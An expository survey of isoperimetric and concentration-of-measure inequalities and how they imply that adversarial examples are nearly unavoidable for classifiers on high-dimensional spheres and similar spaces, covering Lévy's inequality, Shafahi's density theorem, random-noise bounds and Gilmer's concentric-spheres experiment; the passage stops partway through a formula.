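# Isoperimetric inequalities and adversarial examples on spheres, hypercubes and other concentrated spaces

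## Error regions, expansions and what counts as an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that a machine-learning classifier gets wrong even though it differs only slightly from an ordinary input. The best-known cases are images. In 2014 Szegedy and co-workers published pairs of pictures that look identical to a person but that neural networks label differently. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody recount in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) that this work set off an intense search for attacks and defences. Stronger attacks soon broke most of the defences, and some researchers began to suspect that the problem was due less to particular classifiers than to the high-dimensional spaces that contain their inputs.

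Isoperimetric inequalities are the main tool for making that suspicion precise. According to the oldest, the sphere has the smallest area of all closed surfaces in ordinary space that enclose a given volume. Versions for high-dimensional probability spaces set a minimum on how much a set grows when it is expanded to include every point within a short distance. Applied to the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong, such an inequality becomes a theorem about adversarial examples. In suitable spaces, a classifier that errs on 1% of inputs has an error close to almost every input, whatever its design. Mathematicians have proved this for points spread evenly over a sphere, for Gaussian data, for strings of random bits and for several other idealised distributions. Diochnos and colleagues caution that neither their own results nor the other bounds known in 2018 cover the distributions that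 generate images or voices.

### The error region and its expansion

An input x is a point with n coordinates, and n is its dimension. For a greyscale image, each coordinate is the brightness of one pixel. Inputs are drawn at random from an input distribution μ, and μ(A) is the probability that an input falls in the set A. Every input has a true label c(x), which for a photograph is the label a careful person would give. The classifier is a function h that assigns a label h(x) to every possible input. A metric defines the distance between any two inputs.

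Four distances recur in this literature. The L0 or Hamming distance is the number of coordinates in which two points differ. L1 is the sum of the absolute differences, L2 is the straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of the squared differences), and L-infinity is the largest difference in any single coordinate. These distances can rank the same two perturbations in opposite orders. For example, a 28 by 28 pixel image has 784 coordinates, each between 0 and 1. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 moves the image by 0.1 in L-infinity, 2.8 in L2, 78.4 in L1 and 784 in L0. Turning one black pixel white moves it by 1 in all four. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difference with a photograph of an ox, in which an L-infinity perturbation leaves visible marks on the smooth sky, while an L0 perturbation is hard to see in the grass.

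The error region E is the set of inputs on which the classifier's label differs from the true one:

E = {x : h(x) ≠ c(x)}.

The probability μ(E) of the error region E is the error rate. An adversary with perturbation budget r can move an input by a distance of at most r, so it can turn an input x into an error exactly when some point of E lies within distance r of x. The set of such inputs is the r-expansion of E, written E_r, and its probability μ(E_r) is the adversarial risk. At r = 0, the adversarial risk equals the error rate.

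One can also measure how far the adversary has to move an input to reach an error. The average distance to error, d(E), is the mean over random inputs x of d(x, E), the distance from x to the nearest point of E. It equals the integral of 1 − μ(E_r) over all budgets r ≥ 0. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) use this identity in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* to turn bounds on one measure into bounds on the other.

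For example, if the inputs are spread evenly over a square of side 1 and the classifier errs on a vertical strip of width 0.02 down the middle, the error rate is 2%. An adversary with a budget of 0.1 can reach the strip from up to 0.1 away on either side, so the expansion is a strip of width 0.22 and the adversarial risk is 22%. The average distance to error is 0.24.

Other regions of the same area give quite different adversarial risks. With the same budget, the risk is about 10% if the errors form a disc in the middle of the square, and about 5% if they form a quarter-disc in a corner. If they form a hundred specks on an evenly spaced ten-by-ten grid, every point of the square is within 0.1 of an error and the risk is 100%. So the error rate alone does not determine the adversarial risk, but it may determine a minimum. The isoperimetric problem is to find that minimum by identifying which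 set of a given probability expands least. The classical problem about surfaces is the case of very small r, because a thin expansion adds a layer whose volume is roughly the surface area times r.

If every set of probability p has an r-expansion of probability at least g(p, r), then every classifier with error rate p has adversarial risk at least g(p, r). The architecture, the training data and any defence added later can change the shape of the error region E, but the bound depends on the classifier only through its error rate, μ(E). Lowering the error rate is therefore the only way to lower the bound. A classifier with no errors has an empty error region, so its expansion is also empty.

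Such a bound shows that nearby errors exist, but not that anyone can find them. Diochnos and colleagues call these definitions information-theoretic. They place no limit on the adversary's computing time and assume full knowledge of the classifier, the true labelling and the input distribution. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues note in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018) that finding a neural network's nearest error is NP-hard in general. Experimenters therefore rely on search methods that may miss it.

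### Why high dimension matters

A classifier on the square is fairly safe from adversarial examples if its errors are all in one corner. On many of the high-dimensional spaces that mathematicians have studied, no arrangement of the errors gives that kind of safety, and a short calculation on the sphere shows why.

A point on the unit sphere in n dimensions is at distance 1 from the origin, so the squares of its n coordinates add up to 1. If we choose the point uniformly at random, all the coordinates have the same distribution, so each square has mean 1/n. Each coordinate has mean zero by symmetry, so its standard deviation is 1/√n.

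The equator is the set of points whose first coordinate is zero, and a point's height is its first coordinate. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1% of the sphere lies more than ten standard deviations from the equator, so a slab that extends 10/√n above and below it holds at least 99% of the points in any dimension. For large n, a coordinate follows a normal distribution almost exactly (Gilmer and colleagues checked this numerically for n = 500), so a much thinner slab, of half-width 3/√n, holds about 99.7% of the points.

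The share of a sphere's surface within height 0.1 of the equator grows with the dimension n. It is 10% for n = 3, 23% for n = 10, about 68% for n = 100, and about 99.8% for n = 1,000. These figures are the same for every choice of axis, so in high dimension, unlike in three dimensions, a typical point is close to the equator of almost every axis.

If the errors fill the lower half of the sphere, a point at small height t in the upper half is about t away from them. Perturbations of up to 3/√n can therefore move all but about 0.13% of the sphere into the error region. For n = 1,000 that limit is 0.095, whereas two random points on the sphere are typically 1.41 apart.

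Half the sphere is an unrealistically large error region, but a small one can be almost as easy to reach. Consider a cap, the part of a sphere on one side of a plane, that holds just 1% of the points. It starts at a height of about 2.33/√n above the equator, which is 0.074 for n = 1,000. Nearly all the other points lie near the equator too, so a perturbation of 0.17 is enough to reach the cap from all but about 0.13% of the sphere. Lévy's inequality extends this calculation to error regions of any shape, because it shows that caps expand least among all sets of equal probability.

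Mathematicians call this property concentration of measure: every set of probability at least one half has an r-expansion of probability close to 1, for small r. They quantify it with the concentration function

α(r) = 1 − inf {μ(A_r) : μ(A) ≥ 1/2},

the largest probability that can remain outside the r-expansion of a set of probability at least one half. A quickly falling α(r) also constrains much smaller sets. Mahloujifar and colleagues reach them in two steps, with one expansion from an error region of perhaps 1% to half the space and a second from half to nearly all of it. To bound α(r) one need not know which set expands least, and mathematicians have other routes to such bounds, among them differential geometry and the theory of martingales. The price is usually a worse constant.

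Concentration also applies to functions. On a high-dimensional sphere, any function that changes by at most t when its argument moves by t stays close to its mean at almost every point, a result whose constants *Optimal constants in concentration inequalities on the sphere* (2024) examines carefully. The distance d(x, E) is such a function, so in a concentrated space nearly all inputs lie at nearly the same distance from the error region, and adversarial risk rises from low to high within a narrow range of budgets around d(E). Gilmer and colleagues saw this in networks they trained. The distances they measured clustered so tightly that they could take the average as roughly the budget at which half the inputs become vulnerable.

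### Three definitions of an adversarial example

Everything above assumes that an attack succeeds when the perturbed input lands in the error region. Much of the literature uses other criteria. Diochnos and colleagues sort them by what one compares with h(x′), the classifier's label for the perturbed input x′:

- Under the error-region definition, the comparison is with the true label of the new point, and the attack succeeds if h(x′) ≠ c(x′).
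- Under the prediction-change definition, it is with the classifier's own label for the original point, and the attack succeeds if h(x′) ≠ h(x).
- Under the corrupted-instance definition, it is with the true label of the original point, and the attack succeeds if h(x′) ≠ c(x). The name reflects a different task, that of recovering the label of an input from a damaged copy.

They differ in a simple example where the input is a temperature and the true label is "hot" at 50 degrees or above and "cold" below. The classifier has learned a threshold of 52 instead, so its error region runs from 50 up to 52.

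| Original input → new input | Classifier's label for new input | Error region | Prediction change | Corrupted instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 → 51 | cold | success | success | success |
| 49 → 51 | cold | success | failure | failure |
| 49 → 53 | hot | failure | success | success |
| 51 → 53 | hot | failure | success | failure |
| 51, unmoved | cold | success | failure | success |

Two of the definitions count the result of moving from 49 to 53 as an adversarial example, even though the temperature has become hot and the classifier correctly labels it hot.

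If no permitted perturbation changes the true label, then c(x′) = c(x), and the error-region and corrupted-instance definitions coincide. If the classifier was also right about the original input, all three definitions coincide. Both conditions are reasonable for a correctly classified photograph and a perturbation too small to see, which is why much experimental work can ignore the distinction. The conditions do not hold in general, and Diochnos and colleagues give a textbook learning problem on bit strings for which the definitions lead to markedly different amounts of robustness.

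The definitions disagree most clearly about a perfect classifier, whose error region is empty. Under the error-region definition, its adversarial risk is zero at every budget and its average distance to error is infinite. Under the other two definitions, the same classifier can have a large adversarial risk, because a perturbation can move inputs near a true boundary across it. Diochnos and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer the error-region definition, the only one of the three that guarantees that a successful adversarial example is a mistake. That definition is hard to apply in practice because the true label of an arbitrary perturbed input is seldom known. Diochnos and colleagues accept that the other definitions may then serve as approximations, but they distinguish defining robustness from estimating it. Suggala and co-workers proposed a stricter hybrid in 2018, which requires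 h(x′) to differ from both c(x) and c(x′).

Gilmer and colleagues, Diochnos and colleagues, and Mahloujifar and colleagues prove theorems about the error region. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) define adversarial examples by prediction change in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*. Shafahi and colleagues use a corrupted-instance definition. They draw a point from a class and count a new point as adversarial if the classifier places it in any other class.

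These papers all use the same inequalities but apply them to different sets. For prediction change, the expanded set consists of all points to which the classifier does not give one chosen label. If no label covers more than half of the space, this set has probability at least one half, and in a concentrated space a small expansion of it covers almost everything. The argument does not depend on the error rate, so the bound applies even to a perfect classifier. For such a classifier, however, each "attack" that the bound guarantees crosses a true class boundary and produces no mistake. The error-region theorems require a positive error rate, but the adversarial examples they guarantee are real errors.

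### From Lévy to the papers of 2018

The mathematics is much older than its application to adversarial examples. Paul Lévy set out the isoperimetric inequality for the sphere in a 1951 book and was the first to notice that it makes high-dimensional spheres concentrated. Harper solved the corresponding problem for bit strings in 1966. In the early 1970s Vitali Milman gave a new proof of Dvoretzky's theorem that every convex body of high enough dimension has almost spherical sections. According to *Maximal Inequalities and Some Applications* (2022), he built the proof on Lévy's estimate for the volume of a spherical cap. Ledoux, in *The concentration of measure phenomenon*, dates the "real birth" of the subject to that proof. *Concentration inequalities with exchangeable pairs* places the revival of Lévy's idea somewhat later, in papers by Amir and Milman and by Gromov and Milman, and credits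 Amir and Milman with the concentration function.

Borell, and separately Sudakov and Tsirelson, settled the Gaussian case in the 1970s. In 1986 Milman and Schechtman published a book on high-dimensional normed spaces, and many later authors took their version of the sphere inequality from it. From 1988 Talagrand extended the theory to product spaces, where each coordinate is drawn independently from its own distribution. *Concentration of Measure and Isoperimetric Inequalities in Product Spaces* is the systematic account. Marton found short proofs using information theory. *Large Deviations Principle for Isoperimetry and Its Equivalence to Nonlinear Log-Sobolev Inequalities* (2025) studies how sets of exponentially small probability expand, where the behaviour differs fundamentally from ordinary concentration.

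Several groups applied these tools to classifiers within a single year. *Adversarial Spheres*, the original title of a paper Gilmer and colleagues released in early 2018, studied points on two concentric spheres and bounded the average distance to error in terms of the error rate. Fawzi and colleagues assumed that a smooth function turns Gaussian random vectors into images, and applied the Gaussian inequality to the vectors. Diochnos and colleagues used Harper's theorem for uniformly random bit strings under Hamming distance. Shafahi and colleagues treated both the sphere and the unit cube, and allowed uneven data distributions as long as no class is too dense anywhere.

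Mahloujifar and colleagues then replaced the separate analyses of individual spaces with one general analysis that assumes the space is concentrated. They obtained bounds of the same order for the sphere, Gaussian data and bit strings, though with weaker constants, and covered many spaces that nobody had yet studied in this context, including the space of possible training sets. In the conference version of *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2019) list the work of Shafahi and colleagues and a paper by Dohmatob as concurrent. They also point out that Gilmer's proof extends beyond its stated result to any classification problem with inputs uniform on a sphere, and that Fawzi's proof, stated for prediction change, also applies to the error region.

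## Data spread evenly over a sphere: Lévy's inequality

The sphere is one of the few spaces for which mathematicians have solved the isoperimetric problem exactly. *Large Deviations Principle for Isoperimetry and Its Equivalence to Nonlinear Log-Sobolev Inequalities* lists it with Gaussian space among these spaces and gives caps as its optimal sets. The exact solution makes the sphere a good place to follow each step of the argument from the geometry to the classifier.

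For inputs spread evenly over the unit sphere, μ(A) is the share of the surface that a set A covers. The distance between two points can be either the straight-line (L2) distance or the geodesic distance, which is measured along the surface and equals the angle between the points in radians. The straight-line distance is shorter by a factor of at most π/2, and for points 0.1 apart the two distances differ by less than 0.05%.

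Lévy's inequality compares an arbitrary set A with a cap C of the same measure. In the form stated by Klartag (2025), in *Isoperimetric inequalities in high-dimensional convex sets*, it is

μ(A_r) ≥ μ(C_r) for every r > 0.

Therefore, no arrangement of a fixed amount of error keeps it farther from the rest of the sphere than a single cap does.

### Why caps expand least

One proof uses an operation called two-point symmetrisation and needs little beyond reflections. According to *Stability of the isodiametric problem on the sphere* (2022), Wolontis introduced the operation and Benyamini applied it to the sphere. The version below follows Klartag and covers sets that fill at least half the sphere. He notes that almost the same proof works for sets of other sizes.

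Fix a distance r. A compactness argument shows that, among all closed sets that cover at least half the sphere, some have the smallest r-expansion. Call these sets minimisers. We want to show that the southern hemisphere is one of them.

A mirror through the centre of the sphere pairs each point with its reflection. We call the side containing the south pole the southern side. To symmetrise a set A, we consider each pair. If A contains both points or neither, we leave the pair unchanged. If A contains only one, we move that point to the southern side if it is not already there. Reflection preserves area, so the new set A′ has the same measure as A.

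The r-expansion does not grow either. This depends on the fact that two points on the same side of the mirror are at least as close to each other as either is to the other's reflection. Let x be a point in A′ and y a point within r of x, and let x* and y* be their reflections.

- If A contains both x and x*, then A_r contains both y and y*, and symmetrising A_r leaves them in place.
- If A contains only one of x and x*, then x is on the southern side. When y is on that side too, A_r contains y or y*, and symmetrising A_r puts a point at y.
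- If A contains only one of x and x* and y is on the northern side, then y* is at least as close to x as y is. Both y and y* are then within r of x, and by reflection within r of x*, so A_r contains them both.

In every case y belongs to the symmetrised version of A_r. The expansion of A′ therefore lies inside a set with the same measure as A_r, so symmetrising a minimiser produces another minimiser.

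Choose the minimiser with the most area in the southern hemisphere, and suppose that it leaves a gap there. It covers at least half the sphere, so it also has area in the north. Place the mirror so that it swaps a small patch of the gap with a northern patch where the set has area. Symmetrising moves that area into the gap and takes nothing out of the southern hemisphere. The result is a minimiser with more area in the south, which contradicts the choice. So the chosen set contains the whole southern hemisphere, and the hemisphere's expansion is no larger than the minimum.

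### The half-sphere bound

Lévy's inequality reduces a question about all sets to a calculation about one. The points further than r from the southern hemisphere are those more than an angle r above the equator. At an angle θ above the equator, the sphere's cross-section is a smaller sphere of radius cos θ, and its area is proportional to cos θ raised to the power n − 2. For large n this falls very quickly as θ grows, because cos θ is at most exp(−θ²/2). Shafahi and colleagues take the resulting bound from Milman and Schechtman's book:

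α(r) ≤ √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)r²/2).

The constant √(π/8) is about 0.63. At r = 0.1, the bound implies that at most 38% of the sphere can lie out of reach when n = 100, 0.42% when n = 1,000, and about one part in 7 million when n = 3,072. The true shares for a hemisphere are about 16%, 0.08% and one part in 70 million. The bound is therefore two to nine times too large in these cases, but that gap is small compared with how much the shares fall as n grows.

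Klartag gives a short argument by Gromov and Milman that reaches the same conclusion without using caps, though with worse constants. Let A cover half the sphere and let B be the set of points at straight-line distance r or more from A. The midpoint between a point of A and a point of B is at most √(1 − r²/4) from the centre of the ball. In high dimension, a slightly smaller ball has far less volume, so the set of these midpoints has small volume. But the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a theorem of 1887 about sums of sets, implies that the set of midpoints between two solid regions has volume at least the geometric mean of their volumes. Applying this to A and B, after thickening them into thin shells to give them volume, shows that the measure of B is at most roughly a constant times exp(−nr²/4). The exponent is half as large as in the half-sphere bound.

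### From half a sphere to a class of data

Shafahi and colleagues use the half-sphere bound to prove a theorem about classifiers. They allow several classes of data, each with its own probability density on the sphere. The density bound V_c is the highest density of class c relative to the uniform distribution. A class spread evenly over the whole sphere has V_c = 1, and one spread evenly over a hemisphere has V_c = 2.

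A classifier divides the sphere into regions, one for each label. The theorem requires a class's label to cover at most half the sphere, and at most one class can fail this condition. For a class c that meets it, the proof has four steps.

1. Let A be the set of points that receive some label other than c. It covers at least half the sphere.
2. By the half-sphere bound, the r-expansion of A covers all but √(π/8)·exp(−(n − 1)r²/2) of the sphere.
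3. The points outside that expansion form the safe set. The classifier labels them c, and no other label occurs within distance r.
4. The data of class c are at most V_c times as dense as the uniform distribution, so a random point of class c falls in the safe set with probability at most V_c times the set's measure.

With probability at least

1 − V_c · √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)r²/2),

a random point of class c is therefore either misclassified already or within distance r of a point with a different label. The theorem measures r along the surface. The L2 and L-infinity distances between two points are never larger than the geodesic distance, so the guarantee also holds for them, and for L-infinity it is much stronger than the authors' corresponding result on the cube.

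Suppose two classes each fill one hemisphere and n = 3,072. At r = 0.05, the theorem guarantees that at least 97.3% of each qualifying class is either misclassified or within distance r of a point that the classifier gives the other label. If the classifier puts its boundary exactly on the equator, the true figure is about 99.4%.

That classifier makes no mistakes. Like the bounds for prediction change, this theorem holds even without initial error. The "adversarial examples" it guarantees here are points across the equator that the classifier labels correctly.

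The theorem therefore describes a fault in the classifier only when the true label stays the same over a distance r. With modest density bounds, the label often cannot stay the same over that distance. If V_c is at most 1,000, the class must occupy at least 0.1% of the sphere. Lévy's inequality applies to the classes themselves as well as to the classifier's regions, and for n = 3,072 two classes of that size cannot be more than about 0.11 apart. Some points of the two classes are then close together regardless of the classifier.

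### An error region of one per cent

Expanding the error region E instead guarantees actual mistakes, but it requires a positive error rate. If the inputs are uniform on the sphere and μ(E) is 1%, then by Lévy's inequality the adversarial risk is at least what it would be if E were a cap of the same measure.

Under the normal approximation, a 1% cap starts at height 2.33/√n. Expanding the cap by a small r lowers its edge by almost exactly r. After an expansion of 2.33/√n the edge is at the equator, and the expanded cap holds half the sphere. After 4.65/√n the edge is as far below the equator as it was above it at the start, and the expanded cap holds 99%. For any error region E, the general lower bound in this approximation is

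μ(E_r) ≥ Φ(r√n − Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E))).

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates, three for each pixel. At n = 3,072, the two budgets are 0.042 and 0.084. The larger budget is an angle of less than five degrees, or 6% of the typical distance between two random points. An adversary who can move inputs that far can turn at least 99% of them into errors.

A globe is a poor guide to how caps behave in high dimensions. Gilmer and colleagues picture a cap growing towards the equator as the dimension n increases, while its measure stays at 1%. In three dimensions, the cap's edge is 11 degrees from the pole and 79 degrees from the equator. The distance from edge to equator falls to about 13 degrees for n = 100 and 2.4 degrees for n = 3,072.

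Reducing the error rate only slowly increases the budget at which the adversarial risk is certain to reach a given level. The table gives the budgets for 50% and 99% risk when n = 3,072.

| Error rate | Budget for 50% risk | Budget for 99% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.042 | 0.084 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.056 | 0.098 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.067 | 0.109 |
| 1 in a million | 0.086 | 0.128 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.108 | 0.150 |

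Making the classifier ten million times more accurate, from the top row to the bottom, multiplies the budget for 50% risk by only 2.6.

The first of these budgets is also very nearly the average distance to error for a cap, which Gilmer and colleagues use in a theorem about their concentric spheres. Their proof sketch multiplies the distance to the cap by an extra factor of √2 that does not follow from the geometry. The extra factor does not affect the order of magnitude they claim. When they measured the distances from a million random points to actual caps, the averages matched the formula without that factor.

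### Random noise and chosen directions

Random noise almost never finds these errors, even though they are this close to almost every input. A point on the equator is 0.042 from the edge of a 1% cap, so a push of length 0.042 straight towards the pole reaches the edge. A random push of the same length is spread over some 3,000 perpendicular directions, only one of which leads towards the pole. The component in that direction is typically about 1/√n of the total length, or 0.018, so the push changes the height by less than 0.001.

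Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, give an exact bound for a flat decision boundary. Let a point lie at distance ε from the boundary, and draw a perturbation uniformly from a ball of radius δ ≥ ε around it. The probability that the perturbed point lands on the other side is at most

½ · (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

For n = 3,072 and noise twice as long as the shortest attack (δ = 2ε), this is less than 10⁻¹⁹². With noise ten times as long, it is about one in ten million. The chance of crossing reaches around 16% only when the noise is about √n times as long as the shortest attack, or 55 times here.

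Even a random move of 90 degrees from the equator lands in a cap covering 1% of the sphere only 1% of the time. Testing with noise reveals so little because, if the starting point is uniform on the sphere and the direction of the move is random, the endpoint is uniform too. The share of noisy inputs that the classifier gets wrong therefore equals its ordinary error rate, however far the noise moves them.

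Sutton and colleagues study two classes of points in balls of radius 1 whose centres are 2ε apart, with a flat boundary halfway between them. They prove that the gradient of a standard loss function, the quantity that training reduces, points exactly along the shortest route across the boundary, so an attacker doesn't need to search at random. They also show that in high dimension a perturbation that pushes one point well past the boundary will probably do the same to another point of the same class. In the case of a cap, this is because the pole lies in the same direction for every point.

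Their model combines high accuracy, easy attacks and resistance to random noise. If ε = 0.05, n = 10,000 and the data are uniform in each ball, their bounds imply that the classifier errs on fewer than two points in a million. An attack of length 0.1 succeeds on all but about two points in a million, while random noise of up to the same length succeeds at most about three times in 100,000. However, these attacks have the same ambiguity as those in Shafahi's theorem. A shift of 0.1 moves each ball exactly onto the other, so an attack of that length can turn a typical member of one class into a typical member of the other.

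Sutton and colleagues' experiments avoid this difficulty because the perturbed pictures still look like the originals. They trained networks to tell pairs of classes apart in three image collections, and also used two ready-made networks for ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. They attacked each test image using gradients. When an attack worked, they tried 2,000 random perturbations of up to two, five or ten times the length of the attack's perturbation. The noise columns below give the share of attackable images for which at least one of the 2,000 worked.

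| Images | Accuracy | Attack works | Noise, 2× | Noise, 5× | Noise, 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 95.8% | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 99.4% | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| Traffic signs | 98.5% | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 70.8% | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 66.5% | 97.1% | – | – | 1.4% |

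The pattern agrees with the theory, but noise succeeded far more often than predicted. For CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 coordinates, the flat-boundary bound predicts that 2,000 tries with noise ten times as long as the attack's perturbation should succeed on at most 0.02% of images, but they succeeded on 40.6%. Real decision boundaries may curve towards the image, or the attacks may have missed the shortest route and so overstated its length. Either would make noise more effective than the formula allows. Noise was much less effective on ImageNet, as expected with about 150,000 coordinates, though those networks and tasks also differ in other ways.

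Adding noise during training did not help much either. On CIFAR-10, Sutton and colleagues found that even large random perturbations left the networks about as easy to attack as before and considerably less accurate.

### When the data are not evenly spread

Real data do not cover a sphere evenly, and the theorem accounts for this only through V_c. Moderate unevenness has little effect on the theorem, and the error-region argument still holds. If V_c = 1,000 and the classifier errs on 1% of the class, the errors must cover at least one part in 100,000 of the sphere. Expanding the error region until it misses at most one part in 100,000 of the sphere leaves at most 1% of the class out of reach. For n = 3,072, this expansion requires a budget of 0.154, compared with 0.084 for uniform data.

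Shafahi and colleagues list exponentially large densities as one way to escape their bounds. The guarantee is empty once V_c exceeds √(8/π)·exp((n − 1)r²/2), which is about 7.5 million for n = 3,072 and r = 0.1. In high dimension, a class can pass this threshold without being tightly clustered. For example, a class spread evenly over all points within 80 degrees of the north pole would cover most of the hemisphere on a globe, but in 3,072 dimensions that region is such a small part of the sphere that V_c is about 6 × 10²¹.

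If a second class occupies the matching region around the south pole and the decision boundary is the equator, the classifier is perfect and every data point is at least 10 degrees, or 0.175, from the boundary. No shorter perturbation can change any label. The theorem is consistent with this, since at this density it guarantees nothing until r reaches about 0.180. It is also nearly accurate for slightly larger r. In high dimension, nearly all of a cap's area lies close to its edge, so perturbations only slightly longer than 0.175 can move almost every point across the equator.

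If V_c increases like exp(κn) for some fixed κ > 0, the budget at which the guarantee begins tends to √(2κ) as the dimension n grows, instead of shrinking like 1/√n. For two 80-degree caps, the limit is 0.175. High dimension forces the classes towards the boundary only if their density, relative to the uniform distribution, grows more slowly than exponentially.

Data confined to a lower-dimensional surface are a more extreme case, because V_c is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. Suppose the inputs have 3,072 coordinates but are spread evenly over a sphere that spans only 20 of them. A classifier can ignore the other 3,052, so that perturbations along them have no effect. Lévy's inequality still applies within the smaller sphere, with 20 in place of n, and a 1% cap there must expand by about 0.5 to cover half the data.

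## Two concentric spheres: an experiment with a known right answer

Nobody can write down the distribution of photographs, which makes it hard to relate an image classifier's errors to the geometry of its data. Gilmer and colleagues designed a task in which the distribution is known exactly. Each input lies, with equal probability, on one of two concentric spheres, labelled "inner" (radius 1) and "outer" (radius R = 1.3). In most of the experiments the dimension n is 500. To draw an input, one generates 500 independent normal random numbers and rescales the resulting vector to length 1 or 1.3, which spreads the inputs evenly over each sphere.

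A classifier that measures an input's length and compares it with 1.15 makes no errors. The experiment tested how close a neural network comes to this rule when it learns from examples, and where its remaining errors lie.

At the time, several research groups suspected that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, the set of inputs that can occur, and had built defences on that idea. Gilmer and colleagues tested it with an attack that stays on the sphere. From a starting point x, the attack takes a step of length 0.01 in the direction that most increases the network's loss, rescales the result to the length of x, and repeats this up to 1,000 times. Each rescaled point is a possible input with the same true label as x, so if the network was right about x, any error the attack reaches is an adversarial example under all three definitions. Stopping at the first error gives an estimate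 of the distance d(x, E), which can be too long because the search may miss nearer errors, but is never too short.

### No errors in 20 million samples

The first network had two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. It was trained on 50 million points, none used twice. Gilmer and colleagues then tested it on 10 million random points from each sphere and found no errors. They put the error rate below one in ten million, which is slightly too strong a claim, because a network with exactly that error rate would make no errors on such a test about one time in seven.

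Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack still found errors at a mean distance of 0.18. The closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart, so a typical input is much nearer to an error than to any other input in a large sample.

Two-dimensional slices through the input space show how a network can be this accurate and still have errors nearby. In a slice along two random directions, the decision boundary is almost exactly the circle of radius 1.15. In a slice that contains one of the worst errors, the boundary bulges so far outwards that the network confidently labels some points more than 2 from the origin as "inner". In a slice through two such errors, the network misclassifies the entire circle where the slice meets the outer sphere. That circle is such a small part of a sphere in 500 dimensions that random sampling never comes near it.

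The effect depends on the dimension. Gilmer and colleagues repeated the training for n from 10 to 100 in steps of 10, and the attack found no errors for any n below 100. At n = 100 the average distance settled at about 0.7, and at n = 500 at about 0.18. The lower-dimensional networks may still have had errors, but any such errors were much harder to find.

### A network with an ellipsoid for a boundary

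One cannot read off the errors of a ReLU network from its weights. Gilmer and colleagues therefore also trained a simpler network for which one can. It has one hidden layer of 1,000 units, each of which squares its input. The output is

ŷ(x) = w·‖Wx‖² + b,

where W is the matrix of first-layer weights, w is a scalar and b is negative. A positive output means "outer".

Any matrix is a rotation, followed by a stretch along each axis, followed by another rotation. If z is the rotated copy of x and the stretch factors are s₁, …, s₅₀₀, then ‖Wx‖² is the sum of the terms sᵢ²zᵢ². The decision boundary, where the output is zero, is therefore

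Σ αᵢzᵢ² = 1, with αᵢ = w·sᵢ²/(−b).

When all the αᵢ are positive, this is an ellipsoid whose i-th semi-axis has length 1/√αᵢ.

On the inner sphere the squares zᵢ² add up to 1, so the sum Σαᵢzᵢ² is a weighted average of the αᵢ. It can exceed 1 only if some αᵢ exceeds 1, and it then does so where that axis meets the sphere. On the outer sphere the squares add up to R², so the sum can fall below 1 only if some αᵢ is less than 1/R², which is 0.592. The network is therefore perfect if and only if all 500 coefficients lie between 0.592 and 1, which means that every semi-axis of the ellipsoid is between 1 and 1.3 long.

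The quadratic network reached a perfect solution when it was trained, like the ReLU network, on an unlimited supply of new points. It did not when trained on a fixed set of m = 1 million points, although it too made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how far off it was. In the main text, 325 of the 500 coefficients are outside the permitted range and the estimated error rate is 10⁻²⁰. The caption of the histogram that the text cites for this model gives 394 coefficients and 10⁻¹¹, as does a later passage. The two sets of figures may come from different training runs. In both, most of the coefficients are outside the permitted range, and the error rate is far too small to detect by sampling.

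The estimates come from the central limit theorem. A random point on the inner sphere is a vector u of independent standard normal numbers divided by its length, so the network errs on it when Σ(αᵢ − 1)uᵢ² > 0. This sum has mean M = Σ(αᵢ − 1) and variance S² = 2Σ(αᵢ − 1)². If it is roughly normal, the error rate on the inner sphere is about

Φ(M/S).

(The main text prints this formula with the wrong sign and without the square root in S. The derivation in the appendix is correct.)

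In an invented example, half of the αᵢ are 1.1 and the other half are 0.49, so all 500 are out of range. M is then −102.5 and S is 11.6, which gives an estimated error rate of only about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹, because the effects of the coefficients that are too large and those that are too small cancel out on almost every input. The error rate can also be calculated exactly here, since the network errs on an inner point only when the coordinates with αᵢ = 1.1 account for more than 83.6% of its squared length. The exact rate is about 10⁻³⁴, so the normal approximation is poor this far into the tail, and the paper's own exponents are only rough. Yet a typical point needs to move only 0.37 along the sphere to reach an error.

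Further training can damage a correct network. Gilmer and colleagues started the quadratic network with all its coefficients in range and continued to train it. The average loss on test data fell, while the worst-case loss rose steeply, and after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again. Training minimises the average loss, which can fall when the network becomes more confident about typical inputs, even if it also starts to misclassify very rare ones.

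A network can also reach a tiny error rate while ignoring most of its input. For n = 2,000, a classifier that adds up the squares of only 38% of the coordinates and compares the total with a threshold has an estimated error rate of 10⁻¹⁴. Gilmer and colleagues saw this in practice with a quadratic network of 1,000 hidden units in 2,000 dimensions. The network is too small to be perfect, because at least half of its αᵢ must be zero, but its estimated error rates were 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer one.

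### The best possible arrangement of errors

These networks could have been unusually bad at placing their errors. To find out, Gilmer and colleagues compared them with the best arrangement that the sphere allows. Their Theorem 5.1 concerns any model with accuracy p on the inner sphere, for p between 0.5 and 1, and states that

d(E) ≤ O(Φ⁻¹(p)/√n).

The proof rests on Lévy's inequality, by which a cap is the error region farthest from the rest of the sphere. For comparison with experiments they used the approximate curve

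d(E) = Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E))/√n,

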